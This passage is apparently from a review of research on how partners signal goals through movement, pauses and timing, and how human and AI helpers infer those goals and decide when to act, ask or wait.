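If people weigh the effort of signalling against its benefit, they should signal less as their partner becomes more certain. Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* by repeating the bottle task many times. The grasps followed a simple rule, such as "up, down, up", which the uninformed partner did not know but could learn. Informed partners usually stopped signalling once their partner seemed to have learned the rule.

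Candidi and colleagues also compared statistical models of what shaped each person's movements from trial to trial. Informed partners based their signals on the history of the interaction, and pairs with more signalling performed better later on. The effort of signalling in one trial may therefore help the pair in later trials. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because the informed partners chose when to signal, and pairs who signal more may differ in other ways.

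The uninformed partners also imitated the informed ones, and this depended more on the movement they were watching than on past trials. In the original bottle experiment, Sacheli and colleagues found that uninformed partners tended to imitate even when the task required a complementary action, and their joint performance suffered. An exaggerated movement may therefore inform a partner but also lead them to copy it. At the table, this would mean following the informed partner to the teacups when the job is to fetch the milk.

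In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) varied the cost of signalling and the partner's uncertainty. Two people jointly controlled a movement on a flat surface, each in one dimension. One, the sender, knew the position of a hidden target that the other, the receiver, wanted to find. The sender could reveal the position through their own movement, but at a cost.

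The researchers modelled this as a signalling game, which can settle into two kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, the sender moves differently for different targets, so the receiver can infer the target. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender moves the same way whatever the target is, so the receiver has to rely on prior expectations. A pooling equilibrium can be hard to leave because signalling is wasted effort if the receiver ignores the sender's movement, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention if the sender never signals.

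As the model predicted, participants signalled less when signalling took more effort and when the receiver was less uncertain. This is better evidence than the bottle task provides that people weigh the effort of signalling against its benefit, because the experimenters set both the effort and the receiver's uncertainty. In the bottle task, the partner's uncertainty fell only as the trials went on.

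People may not need to signal at all if they can adapt to each other quickly. Pezzulo and colleagues' review describes pairs who tapped their fingers in time while hearing each other. They synchronised as well with a responsive but somewhat irregular partner as they did with a perfectly regular metronome. Adapting like this can correct small timing errors, but not a wrong guess about the goal.

### Simulated partners that learn to stop

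*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) reproduced this rise and fall of signalling with two simulated agents. The agents start at opposite ends of a small maze and have to meet at either a red or a blue button. Only one of them, the informed agent, knows which button is correct. Its shortest route takes three moves along a central corridor, but the first two are the same for both buttons, so its partner can't tell which one it is heading for until the last move. A route around the edge takes five moves but points to one button from the first move.

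The agents choose routes by active inference, a theory of perception and action in which an agent tries to keep its future both desirable and predictable. In simplified form, each route receives a score:

score = expected distance from the preferred outcome + expected uncertainty

Lower scores are better. The informed agent is certain which button is correct, but it doesn't know whether its partner will go there too. It counts this as uncertainty about the joint goal, so taking a route that informs the partner lowers its own score. The informed agent therefore signals without a separate rule for signaling, which the 2013 theory needed.

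Over 100 runs, the informed agent strongly favoured the long route in the first five trials. As the partner became more certain, the long route lost its advantage, and from about the tenth trial the agent was more likely to take the short one. When the researchers removed the uncertainty term from the score, the informed agent signalled much less and the pair's success rate grew more slowly. Maisto and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment with the same maze were also likely to take the short route only when they thought their partner had very little doubt.

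The simulated partners had an easier task than people do because they knew each other's moves exactly and had the same model of the maze. The correct button stayed the same from trial to trial, and each trial ended with feedback on whether it had succeeded, so the uninformed agent could have learned the goal without any signals. The simulations show only that signalling can speed up this learning over repeated trials.

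### How an observer can misread a signal

An observer who expects people to move efficiently can still understand some signals. A wide path to the tea shelf is slightly inefficient for someone getting tea and very inefficient for someone getting soup, so the softmax calculation correctly favours tea. The uninformed agents in the maze also expected efficient movement, and the signals worked on them.

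However, the informed partner's effort to be understood can cause more confusion if the same observer looks for another reason for the extra distance. A helper might conclude that the partner means to stop somewhere on the way, as people did when they saw the dot take a detour in Baker and colleagues' study. A robot that estimates β could take the detour as a sign that the true goal is missing from its list.

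Signals in the timing of a movement are even easier to miss. Suppose an informed partner walks to the cutlery drawer quickly for tea and slowly for soup, and keeps to this code four times out of five. After a quick walk, a helper who knows the code should raise the probability they give to tea from 0.50 to 0.80, while a helper who considers only efficiency stays at 0.50. If the partner has no such code and is simply in a hurry, 0.50 is correct, and the helper who looks for a signal wrongly moves to 0.80.

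A better observer also infers whether the partner is signalling at all. Suppose the helper thinks there is an even chance that the partner is using the code, and that a partner who isn't using it walks quickly half the time. A quick walk then has a probability of 0.65 if the goal is tea and 0.35 if it is soup. The helper's belief in tea becomes 0.65, which is a sensible compromise until the helper has seen more. Pezzulo and colleagues suggested that people could recognise signals similarly, by judging whether a movement fits an ordinary action or a deliberately distinctive one, but they had not tested this.

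In the experiments, people signal more when their partner can see them, when signaling takes little effort and when the partner still seems uncertain, which is often early in an interaction. A robot that learns how someone moves during the first few trials could therefore see more exaggerated movements than it will later. If the person then returns to ordinary movements, the robot should not treat this as a change of goal, because the person may think the robot has understood.

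An observer also has to consider whether the other person wants to be understood. Footballers exaggerate movements to mislead opponents, so a goalkeeper who trusts every exaggerated movement will sometimes dive the wrong way. Deception is less of a concern when both people want the same result, such as a meal they are preparing together.

### Can AI models produce and read these signals?

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf tested this with vision-language models in August 2026. Two simulated agents moved around a room with two similar boxes, one containing a reward. Only one agent knew which box held the reward, and it had to help or mislead the other through its movements, gaze and facial expressions. The agents could also talk in every third round. After ten rounds, the box closer to the uninformed agent opened. The researchers ran 200 trials with each of 11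 models.

Most models did not give cues that consistently pointed to either box. With three of them, the uninformed agent finished equally far from both boxes in more than half of the trials. Several others tended to choose the box in the same position whatever their partner did, which sometimes gave them a good score by luck. Telling the informed agent to consider its partner's beliefs made no reliable difference.

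The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 moved and looked towards the reward fairly consistently when it was supposed to help, but its partner's final choice was almost unrelated to these cues. None of the 11 models could both produce clear cues and act on them.

A hybrid system called PCM-LLM, which has a separate component for tracking the partner's beliefs, gave consistent cues and followed them. In one condition, its uninformed agent scored 0.90 for following the cues, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yan and colleagues then trained two versions of InternVL3.5 to imitate the hybrid system's individual actions, but the cues were still inconsistent and the uninformed agents did not learn to follow them. The researchers suspect that a model needs feedback on the outcome of the whole interaction, because copying each step does not teach it what the steps are meant to achieve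 together.

Another test suggested that some models make little use of images. MiniCPM-V4.5 behaved much the same when the researchers replaced its view of the room with a blank image, and a smaller version of InternVL3.5 gave clearer cues without the picture. Every agent also received a written description of where the objects were, so the models could manage without the image.

These results are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, because Yan and colleagues tested only open models with at most 15 billion parameters. They also had no human participants, so it is unclear how well people would do in the same simulated room, or whether the models would do better with a human partner's movements.

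### Do people signal to machines?

In the grasping, tapping and delivery experiments, both partners were people, so the results do not show whether people signal to machines. Vesper and Sevdalis suggest, as an idea for research, that people working with robots may benefit from fast nonverbal cues like these.

In the human results, informed partners stopped exaggerating their movements when the other person could not see the whole movement, so people may not signal to a robot whose camera seems to point elsewhere. They may also stop signaling too early if the robot appears to have inferred the goal when it hasn't. A robot that shows where it is looking and how uncertain it is could therefore get clearer movements from the person it is helping.

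## What do pauses and hesitant movements tell a partner?

A person laying the table may stop halfway to the cupboard. In the tea-or-soup calculation, the helper learns almost nothing from this pause, because standing still wastes about as much time whichever meal the person has in mind. But people do draw conclusions from each other's pauses, which can have three causes that may look the same to a partner. Someone who is unsure may slow down without meaning to. Someone may also pause on purpose, to show that they are unsure or would like the other person to act, much as engineers can program a robot to hesitate. Or a person may just be waiting, and the partner treats the length of the wait as evidence of what that person knows or wants.

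### Does a slow movement mean that someone is unsure?

In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) studied people who had no partner to inform, so any signs of uncertainty in their movements were probably unintentional. Participants saw two images in quick succession, decided which one contained an odd pattern, and answered by moving a marble into a left or right hole. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The less confident they were, the later they started moving and the longer the movement took.

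The same participants then watched 390 clips of two other people moving the marble and rated how confident those people had been. Every clip began 0.3 seconds before the movement, so viewers could not see how long the person had taken to decide. Twelve of the 13 viewers reliably gave faster movements higher ratings, and the ratings rose and fell with the confidence the filmed people had reported. The viewers' ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though less well than the filmed people's own ratings did.

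Viewers seem to have judged confidence against their own speed. Those who moved more slowly than the filmed people tended to rate them as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster tended to rate them as less confident. This held for 11 of the 13 viewers, a small sample. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* followed this up with 69 people, including patients with movement disorders, all of whom adjusted their estimates of confidence to the speed of the movement. A robot has no comparable speed of its own, so it would need to learn how fast a particular person usually moves to avoid mistaking slowness from stiff joints for doubt.

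Observers probably use other cues besides speed. *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* proposes that they also consider how hard the task is and how long the other person took to respond. A long pause before an easy choice would then suggest more doubt than the same pause before a difficult one.

Other kinds of uncertainty can make people faster. *Effects of social intention on movement kinematics in cooperative actions* (Quesque, Lewkowicz and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 21 people put a small wooden peg in the middle of a table. A tone then signalled either the participant or the experimenter to move it on as quickly as possible. When participants did not know who would have to act, their movements were quicker and jerkier than when they knew, even while they were first putting the peg in place and nobody had asked them to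 hurry. The researchers think this uncertainty made people behave as if they were competing. Participants who did not know who would act also started the fast movement about 0.04 seconds later, but they had to tell a high tone from a low one, which alone could explain the delay.

People can also slow down for a partner's benefit, which a helper could mistake for doubt. Participants took 0.41 seconds to start placing a peg when they knew the experimenter would pick it up next, compared with 0.32 seconds when they would pick it up themselves. They also lifted it slightly higher when the experimenter was next. Quesque and colleagues suggest that this might attract the partner's attention and give them time to prepare.

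### When a group follows its most confident member

In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two, three or four people made a decision that they could settle only by moving. Four blurred striped patches flashed on a shared touchscreen for half a second, one of them tilted differently from the rest. Each person privately entered which patch they thought it was and how confident they were. Everyone then dragged a small circle towards one of four corners, and the trial ended when all the circles were in the same corner. Cardboard barriers hid the participants from one another, except for their arms.

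People who were more confident moved faster towards their preferred corner during the first second. Groups were also more likely to adopt the private answers of people who set off early and moved quickly, whether those answers were right or wrong. When confident people were wrong, they were the slowest to change direction. In groups of four, a minority prevailed about as often as a majority, although agreement took longer when the minority prevailed.

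Across the 44 groups analysed, the joint decision was right about 11 percentage points more often than the average member's private answer, but about 5 points less often than the best member's. Only 11 groups beat their best member. Groups improved during the session although their members' private answers did not, so they seem to have learned to read each other or to agree more sensibly.

Badly calibrated confidence is one likely reason why most groups fell short of their best member. Confidence is well calibrated when people are surer of answers that are more likely to be right. The researchers measured how well each person's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.60. Movement speed would also score 0.60 if someone moved quickly in 60 per cent of the trials where they were right and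 40 per cent of those where they were wrong, and slowly in the rest. If they were right half the time, a quick movement should raise a partner's belief in their answer only from 0.50 to 0.60, no more than a single step towards the tea shelf did. A group that follows the first person to move quickly is therefore giving that movement far too much weight.

There are other possible reasons. Four corners are harder to negotiate than two, and people might move fast because they are confident, want to persuade the others, or just want to get there. Wobbly movements were especially hard to interpret. People whose speed varied more tended to have less influence if they had the wrong answer but more if they had the right one, perhaps because those with the right answer were slowing down to bring the others along.

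Coucke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the confidence visible in people's movements was shown deliberately. The marble experiment suggests that some of it is unintentional, since people moved more slowly when unsure even with nobody to signal to. To find out how much is deliberate, researchers could hide people's hands from the other group members in some trials, as Vesper and Richardson did with their tapping partners, and see whether the difference between sure and unsure movements shrinks.

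### How silence becomes evidence

Even a partner who does not move can be informative. In *The Mind*, a cooperative card game, players can judge what a partner holds only from how long the partner waits. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, used a two-player version with cards numbered from 1 to 100. Each player gets one card in the first level, two in the second and so on up to ten. Together they must play all the cards in ascending order, without talking, signalling or taking turns. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one is an error.

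The simplest strategy, called the linear strategy, is to wait in proportion to the gap between the last card played and one's own lowest card. At half a second per number, a player who holds 30 at the start of a level waits 15 seconds. Players who keep exactly the same tempo make no mistakes, but they learn nothing from each other's silence.

The Bayesian strategy uses that silence. A partner with a low card would probably have played it by now, so every second without a card makes a high one more likely. The researchers express this with the probability that the partner is still silent after t seconds if their lowest card is k:

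P(silent until t | lowest card is k) = exp(−(t ÷ (τ × (k − c)))²)

Here c is the last card played, or 0 at the start of a level, and τ is the tempo in seconds per number. With a tempo of 0.5, the probability that a partner is still silent after 5 seconds is 0.37 if their card is 10 and 0.97 if it is 60. The player multiplies these figures by the prior probability of each card and applies Bayes' rule, as the helper did with steps towards the tea shelf. The player then plays as soon as the probability that their own card is the lower one reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.85.

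Suppose each player has one card and yours is 30. Of the 99 cards your partner could hold, 70 are higher, so you start with a belief of 0.71 that yours should go first. After 5 seconds of silence, the belief is 0.82. After about 6.7 seconds, it reaches 0.85 and you play, in less than half the time the linear strategy takes. If you hold 10, the belief starts at 0.91, so you play at once.

Some of the artificial partners also adjusted their tempo to the other player's. After each card, they calculated how many seconds had passed per number and moved their own tempo 30 per cent of the way towards that figure. For example, if a player took 10 seconds to go from 20 to 30, a partner with a tempo of 0.5 seconds per number would slow to 0.65.

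### How people and AI models played

Yang and colleagues paired 150 people with five kinds of artificial partner, 30 people to each kind. Four kinds were linear or Bayesian, each with or without tempo adjustment, and the fifth was random, playing with a probability of one half every second. The researchers avoided pairing people with each other because it would have been hard to tell who was adapting to whom. Participants could earn a bonus for playing quickly and accurately.

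People generally achieved the best combination of speed and accuracy with Bayesian partners. When the researchers compared six models of the participants' timing, a Bayesian model fitted best for people with Bayesian partners or with linear partners that adjusted their tempo. For people with random or fixed linear partners, the best fit was a much cruder model in which they waited about the same time whatever cards they held. So people may draw inferences from a partner's silence when that partner's timing makes this useful. The artificial partners used a threshold of 85 per cent confidence for acting. In the model fitted to people, the chance of playing rose gradually with confidence, so the study does not show that people need to be 85 per cent sure before they act.

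People also improved during a game. The researchers compared the first and last thirds of each player's 55 cards for the partners that adjusted their tempo:

| Player | Partner | Errors in the first third | Errors in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points over the same period, which suggests that the people did most of the adapting. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6, a model from OpenAI, adapted little. This is clear with linear partners but less so with Bayesian partners, where GPT-6 improved by 2.8 points and people improved by 3.9. The researchers had only ten GPT-6 games with each partner. GPT-6 also made fewer errors than people throughout, so it had less need to adapt.

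GPT-6 and other models took part in two ways. In the first, three models played the same real-time game as the human participants, acting as computer-use agents that look at screenshots and click as a person would. They succeeded as often as people did but took much longer to finish. The researchers say slow processing alone does not explain this, because with some partners the agents hesitated no longer than people did. The agents may have taken more time in order to be more accurate. In the second, the researchers described the game in text and asked a model at each simulated moment whether to wait or play. In this version, some models were faster and more successful than the most efficient human players.

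However, the timing of these text-based players changed when the researchers asked them every quarter of a second instead of every second, as if they were tracking the number of requests rather than the time elapsed. Larger models did this less. An assistant with the same flaw could start acting sooner just because its camera's frame rate increased.

A few participants tried to influence their partner's timing as well as read it. One described pausing between cards to make the partner slow down. This deliberate signal could work on a partner that adjusts its tempo, but one that only infers cards from silence would mistake the pause for a sign of a high card.

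### When the delay comes from the machine

An AI's processing time can cause the same mistake, even when its judgement is sound. Suppose an agent holds 20, its human partner holds 30, and the agent needs 7 seconds to read the screen and click. A partner who reasons like the Bayesian player will play the 30 after 6.7 seconds, before the agent can play its 20, because the partner infers from the delay that the agent holds a high card.

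Adapting to the agent's tempo may not help if the delay is the same for every card. If the agent takes 4 seconds to play a card only two above the last one, that works out to 2 seconds per number, and the adjustment rule raises the partner's tempo from 0.5 to 0.95 seconds per number in one step. A linear partner with a card 20 above the last would then wait 19 seconds instead of 10. A better partner would estimate the agent's delay separately, and the agent's designers could make this easier by keeping the delay constant and telling people how long it is.

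People interpret delays from AI systems. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first words of each reply. The same model wrote the replies in every condition, so the wait was unrelated to their quality. People who waited 2 seconds still rated the replies as less thoughtful, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 6.1 for both longer waits.

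Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14 per cent suspected a technical fault. For about 45 per cent it made little or no difference. The delays did not change how many prompts people sent, so in this study they affected people's opinion of the machine more than their behaviour. Misreading a delay matters more when someone is laying a table with a robot, because that person has to decide whether to carry on, while a chatbot user can only wait for the reply.

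Appearance also affects how people interpret a delay. In *Wait for It* (2026), a study of language-model characters in virtual reality, thinking gestures made the delay seem like thought instead of a system failure. One participant felt it was polite to wait for a character who appeared to be thinking. Such gestures may be pleasant in conversation, but they could mislead a partner in a shared task, because a character that always scratches its chin while the server responds looks equally thoughtful whether it is unsure of the goal or about to do the right thing.

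### Keeping a goal hidden until the other person has chosen

People sometimes delay showing their goal to see the other person's first. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues asked people to move a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant destinations in as few steps as possible. Fifty people played in each of four conditions: alone, alongside another figure that they believed a person controlled, alongside a real human player, or alone on the screen with someone reading a book in the same room. The researchers told those who shared the grid that the players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same destination.

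Cheng and colleagues used an observer model, based on the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues, to measure when each path revealed its destination. Paths revealed their destinations later when another figure was on the grid, and with a real human player the delay lasted most of the journey. A person nearby reading a book did not cause a delay, so being near someone was not enough. People apparently hesitated because the other player might want one of the destinations.

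Players went to different destinations in 70 per cent of trials with a computer-controlled partner and 66 per cent with a human, although it did not matter whether they chose the same one. When the computer-controlled partner was the first to reveal a destination, people avoided it in 71 per cent of trials. In the 29 trials where the person revealed one first, the two went to different destinations about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. People seem to treat a partner's visible intention as a claim to the destination, much as a driver leaves a parking space to the car already turning towards it.

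People who were not playing alone usually stuck to a destination once they had revealed it. In the last trial, just as each player revealed a destination, the game pushed their figure away from it so that the other destination was now closer. Only 56 per cent of those playing alone still went to the original destination, compared with 86 to 92 per cent in the other three groups. An observer might therefore learn much more from the first clear step than from the earlier part of the path.

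The computer-controlled figure was a simple program that ignored the human player. Participants did not know it was a program, so the experiment cannot show whether people would hold back in the same way for something they knew to be a machine. If they would, a robot that waits for a person to reveal a goal may be paired with someone who is also waiting, and they would lose time even though either could easily have gone first.

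### Unsure and waiting in a longer task

Researchers usually have to infer from behaviour that someone is waiting or confused. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, asked people directly. In each of the 25 pairs in their dataset, a guide typed messages describing a route on a map, and a follower drew the route on a map that showed only the landmarks. In about half of the pairs, the guide could also watch the drawing. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, far longer than a handover or a tap.

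Participants briefly described their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards they reviewed their actions one by one and chose labels for their own reasoning, their partner's state of mind and the team's goal. The dataset contains 2,987 labelled actions. Participants described the goal as unclear and still being worked out in roughly a tenth of cases. They thought their partner was waiting for more information in about 15 per cent of cases, but said this of themselves in only 2 or 3 per cent.

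The last gap is less surprising given that people labelled messages and drawing strokes. Someone who is waiting typically produces neither, so the dataset misses many pauses. People may also have remembered the task as clearer than it was, because someone who knows how the route turned out can easily forget how puzzled they were at the second landmark. The notes made during the task were meant to limit this.

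Chen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict these labels from session records. Four general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, correctly predicted the follower's view of the partner in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, but the guide's in only 34 to 58 per cent. People's reasoning about their own actions was harder still to predict. The most common label for the partner, "understood and aligned", made up about 65 per cent of the answers in the test sessions, so a model could score fairly well by always choosing it. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when someone is waiting or lost, which is what a helper most needs to notice.

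### Is the person unsure about the goal?

Doubt about a partner's goal is only one of the uncertainties in these experiments, and not the most common:

| Study | What people were unsure about | Was it a partner's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Their own answer to a visual question | No |
| Quesque and colleagues | Who would make the next movement | No |
| Coucke and colleagues | Which corner was correct, and which one the others preferred | Partly |
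| Yang and colleagues | The partner's lowest card | No, both players knew the goal |
| Tan and colleagues | What the AI was doing during the wait | No |
| Cheng and colleagues (grid game) | Where the other player was going | Yes, but the players had separate goals |
| Chen and colleagues | The route, and what the partner had understood | Partly |

None of these studies tested whether a helper can infer a partner's goal from a pause alone. The reasoning from silence in *The Mind* should in principle apply to such pauses, provided that a pause is more likely under one goal than another. Suppose the soup bowls are on a shelf that the informed partner can't reach, and the partner stops in front of it. If the probability of this pause is 0.6 when the goal is soup and 0.2 when it is tea, the helper's belief that the goal is soup rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

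The partner may also have stopped because they are distracted or trying to remember something. If the helper thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and a distracted person pauses with a probability of 0.6 whichever meal they are making, then the overall probability of a pause is 0.6 for soup and 0.4 for tea. The helper's belief in soup then rises only to 0.60. If the partner looks up at the bowls and across at the helper, distraction becomes a much less likely explanation, and the helper has good reason to go and reach for the bowls.

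## When should an AI act on a guess about the goal, and when should it wait?

A helper who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the partner is making soup cannot decide from that probability alone whether to fetch the ladle or wait. The helper also needs to know how much time the pair would save if the guess were right and how much they would lose if it were wrong, both conveniently measured in seconds.

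### The action threshold

To commit to a goal is to choose an action that pays off under that goal and costs something under the others, such as fetching the milk before it is clear that the meal is tea. Let p be the probability of tea, B the time that fetching the milk early saves if the meal is tea, and C the time it costs if the meal is soup. On average, fetching the milk is worth:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

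Doing nothing is worth zero, so the helper should fetch the milk only if this figure is positive. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose fetching the right item saves 4 seconds and fetching the wrong one wastes 6, because someone has to put it back and the helper has to start again. The threshold is 6 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.60. If a mistake wastes only 1 second, the threshold falls to 0.20, and a helper with no more useful task could sensibly fetch the milk even if it thinks tea is unlikely.

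Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that offered to open a calendar or draft an appointment when someone read an email. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz compared the four possible outcomes of acting or not acting when the user did or didn't want the service. B is how much acting improves the outcome when the user wants the service, and C is how much it worsens the outcome when they don't. Both depend on the situation, so the threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window does more harm, and lower when they are in a hurry, because missing help does more harm.

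Language-model assistants now use similar rules. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability that a person needs help from the probability that they would accept an offer. Its assistant offers help only if the probability of acceptance is at least C ÷ (C + need × B), where need is the probability that the person needs help, C is the penalty for an unwanted offer and B is the penalty for missing a chance to help. With the penalties from the dinner-table example, the assistant would require a 0.60 chance of acceptance if the need were certain, and 0.75 if the need were only 50 per cent likely.

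### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask the user what they wanted, and Horvitz showed that this option replaces the single threshold with two. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

The same calculation works for a helper who can only help by fetching the milk. Suppose that asking "Is it tea?" delays the pair by 1 second whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, the helper fetches the milk and saves 4 seconds. If it is no, the helper does nothing. Asking therefore saves 4p − 1 seconds on average, where p is the probability of tea, while fetching the milk without asking saves 10p − 6. The helper should do nothing if p is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and fetch the milk without asking if it is higher. A longer delay narrows the range in which asking is best, and at 2.4 seconds the range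 disappears.

Asking helps more when the helper could fetch either the milk or the ladle, because a "no" also tells it which one to fetch. Asking then saves 3 seconds however likely the helper thinks each goal is, and it is better than acting on a guess until one goal reaches a probability of 0.90.

Asking looks very attractive from these figures, but they depend on the question taking only a second. The partner has to listen, think and reply, perhaps while carrying a full teapot. Some questions are also pointless. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that a question has no value as information if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Their paper, *Proactive Service Agents*, surveys AI agents that offer help without instructions.

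### How long is it worth watching?

Now suppose the helper can't ask and has to infer the goal from the partner's steps. As before, tea and soup start out equally likely, and each step has a 60 per cent chance of going towards the correct shelf. Fetching the correct item at once saves 4 seconds, and each step the helper waits reduces that saving by half a second. The helper decides in advance how many steps to watch, then either commits to the more likely goal or does nothing, whichever is worth more.

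| Steps watched | Saving if right | Action threshold when a mistake costs 6 s | Expected saving when a mistake costs 6 s | Expected saving when a mistake costs 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 s | 0.60 | 0 s | 1.50 s |
| 1 | 3.5 s | 0.63 | 0 s | 1.70 s |
| 2 | 3.0 s | 0.67 | 0.12 s | 1.40 s |
| 3 | 2.5 s | 0.71 | 0.16 s | 1.27 s |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 0.75 | 0.11 s | 0.94 s |

When a mistake wastes 6 seconds, the helper should not commit after one step, because the belief of 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.63. After two steps, there is a 36 per cent chance that both steps went towards the correct shelf and a 16 per cent chance that both went towards the wrong one. The helper commits in either case, so the expected saving is 0.36 × 3 − 0.16 × 6, or 0.12 seconds. In the remaining 48 per cent of cases, the steps cancel out and the helper does nothing.

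Three steps are best. A fourth would make the helper's guess more reliable, but it would cut the time the helper could save by another half-second and leave fewer cases with strong enough evidence to act on.

The answer changes when mistakes waste little time. If a wrong act wastes 1 second, the helper can guess immediately and still save 1.5 seconds on average. Watching one step first is slightly better, saving 1.7 seconds, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 60 per cent. Watching a second step delays the helper by half a second without raising that chance further, because the second step either agrees with the first or cancels it out.

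A helper that can reconsider after every step should sometimes wait even when its belief has passed the threshold for acting. Suppose a mistake again wastes 6 seconds and the partner has taken two steps towards the tea shelf. The belief in tea is 0.69, just above the threshold of 0.67, and fetching the milk now saves 0.23 seconds on average. But there is a 54 per cent chance that the next step will also be towards the tea shelf, in which case fetching the milk will save 0.56 seconds on average. If the step goes the other way, the helper can still do nothing, which saves no time. Waiting therefore saves an average of 0.54 × 0.56, or 0.30 seconds, which is more than the helper would save by acting now.

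Tang and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. An agent that stays silent can still act later, so acting has to be worth more than waiting, not just more than zero. For the same reason, they warn that a fixed probability threshold may not be optimal. In the dinner-table case, the flexible helper commits only after three steps in the same direction, and saves the same 0.16 seconds as a helper who planned from the start to watch three steps.

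Waiting can be useful even when the goal is clear. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with long emails than with short ones before accepting help with their calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with long emails. The harm from failing to help or from interrupting can also change during a task. Fu and colleagues point out that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that an unwanted offer does less harm once someone is visibly stuck, though their own assistant treats both harms as fixed.

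### Actions that help under either goal

Even the best waiting policy saves only 0.16 seconds when mistakes waste a lot of time. The helper can do much better by fetching the spoons, a general action that helps with both tea and soup. If this saves 1 second under either goal, the helper can do it immediately, whatever it believes about the goal. The helper may also be able to watch the partner while fetching them. In that case, if fetching the spoons takes as long as three of the partner's steps and leaves the helper free afterwards, the total expected saving is about 1.16 seconds.

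General actions are most useful when specific ones are risky. When a mistake wastes only 1 second, however, an early guess is a better choice than the spoons because it saves 1.5 seconds or more.

A robot in a real home needs a way to find them. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, describe a simulated household helper that samples possible goals, predicts what the person would do next under each, and looks for intermediate steps that many of these plans share. It then scores each step roughly as follows:

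value = probability that the step is needed × time saved − the helper's effort − extra disturbance to the room

For example, if plates appear in nine of ten sampled plans and the helper can bring them three steps sooner than the person could, the expected saving is 2.7 steps, before subtracting the other two terms. The disturbance term discourages the helper from leaving unneeded objects around and gives it a reason to put things back if its guess changes.

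In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, a person picks up two forks. The helper infers that they will also need two plates, but it can't tell whether they will eat at the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands the plates to the person instead of guessing where to put them. The helper acts on the part of the goal that is nearly certain and leaves the uncertain part to the person, who knows the answer.

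LookOut did something similar with dates. If an email mentioned a meeting but the program could not work out the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Horvitz describes this as doing less but doing it correctly, since the user can easily finish the job from there.

A general action is not always available. If two objects lie on opposite sides of a robot's hand, moving the hand towards one moves it away from the other. Even when a general action is available, it may save too little to be worth the distraction of someone else moving around the kitchen.

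### Three ways to use a belief over goals

In the simplest policy, the helper waits until one goal is probable enough, then acts as if that goal were certain. For example, *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) instructs a language-model assistant to propose a task when it is highly confident that the task would help, and to do nothing while the user's intent is unclear.

An assistant that waits until it is confident about the goal may help too late to be useful. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards a piece of food. An assistant that helped only after predicting the right piece took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough, and helped for only 31 per cent of the time. The most tedious part of the job was turning the fork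 to point downwards, which the assistant could have done without knowing the goal because every piece on the plate required it.

A second policy avoids this delay by using the probabilities of all the candidate goals to choose each action. For each available action, the helper calculates how much time it would save or lose under each goal, weights these amounts by the goals' probabilities, and chooses the action with the best average. At the start of the dinner-table task, fetching the milk or the ladle loses 1 second on average and fetching the spoons saves 1 second, so the helper goes for the spoons and keeps watching. As tea becomes more likely, the milk becomes the better choice, without any switch from predicting to acting.

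Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, tested this policy with a person and a robot wrapping gifts. They adapted an algorithm that Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had developed for robots that a person controls remotely. The person had to tie a ribbon round each of four boxes and the robot had to stamp each one, in any order. It was hard to tie a bow while the robot's hand was in the way, so the robot had to work out which box the person was going to and choose another.

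The algorithm repeats three steps many times as the person moves:

1. It tracks the person's hand and estimates the probability of each box by inverse planning.
2. For each box the person might be heading for, it calculates how costly it would be for the robot to reach one of the others after making a given movement.
3. It averages these costs over the belief and makes the movement with the lowest average.

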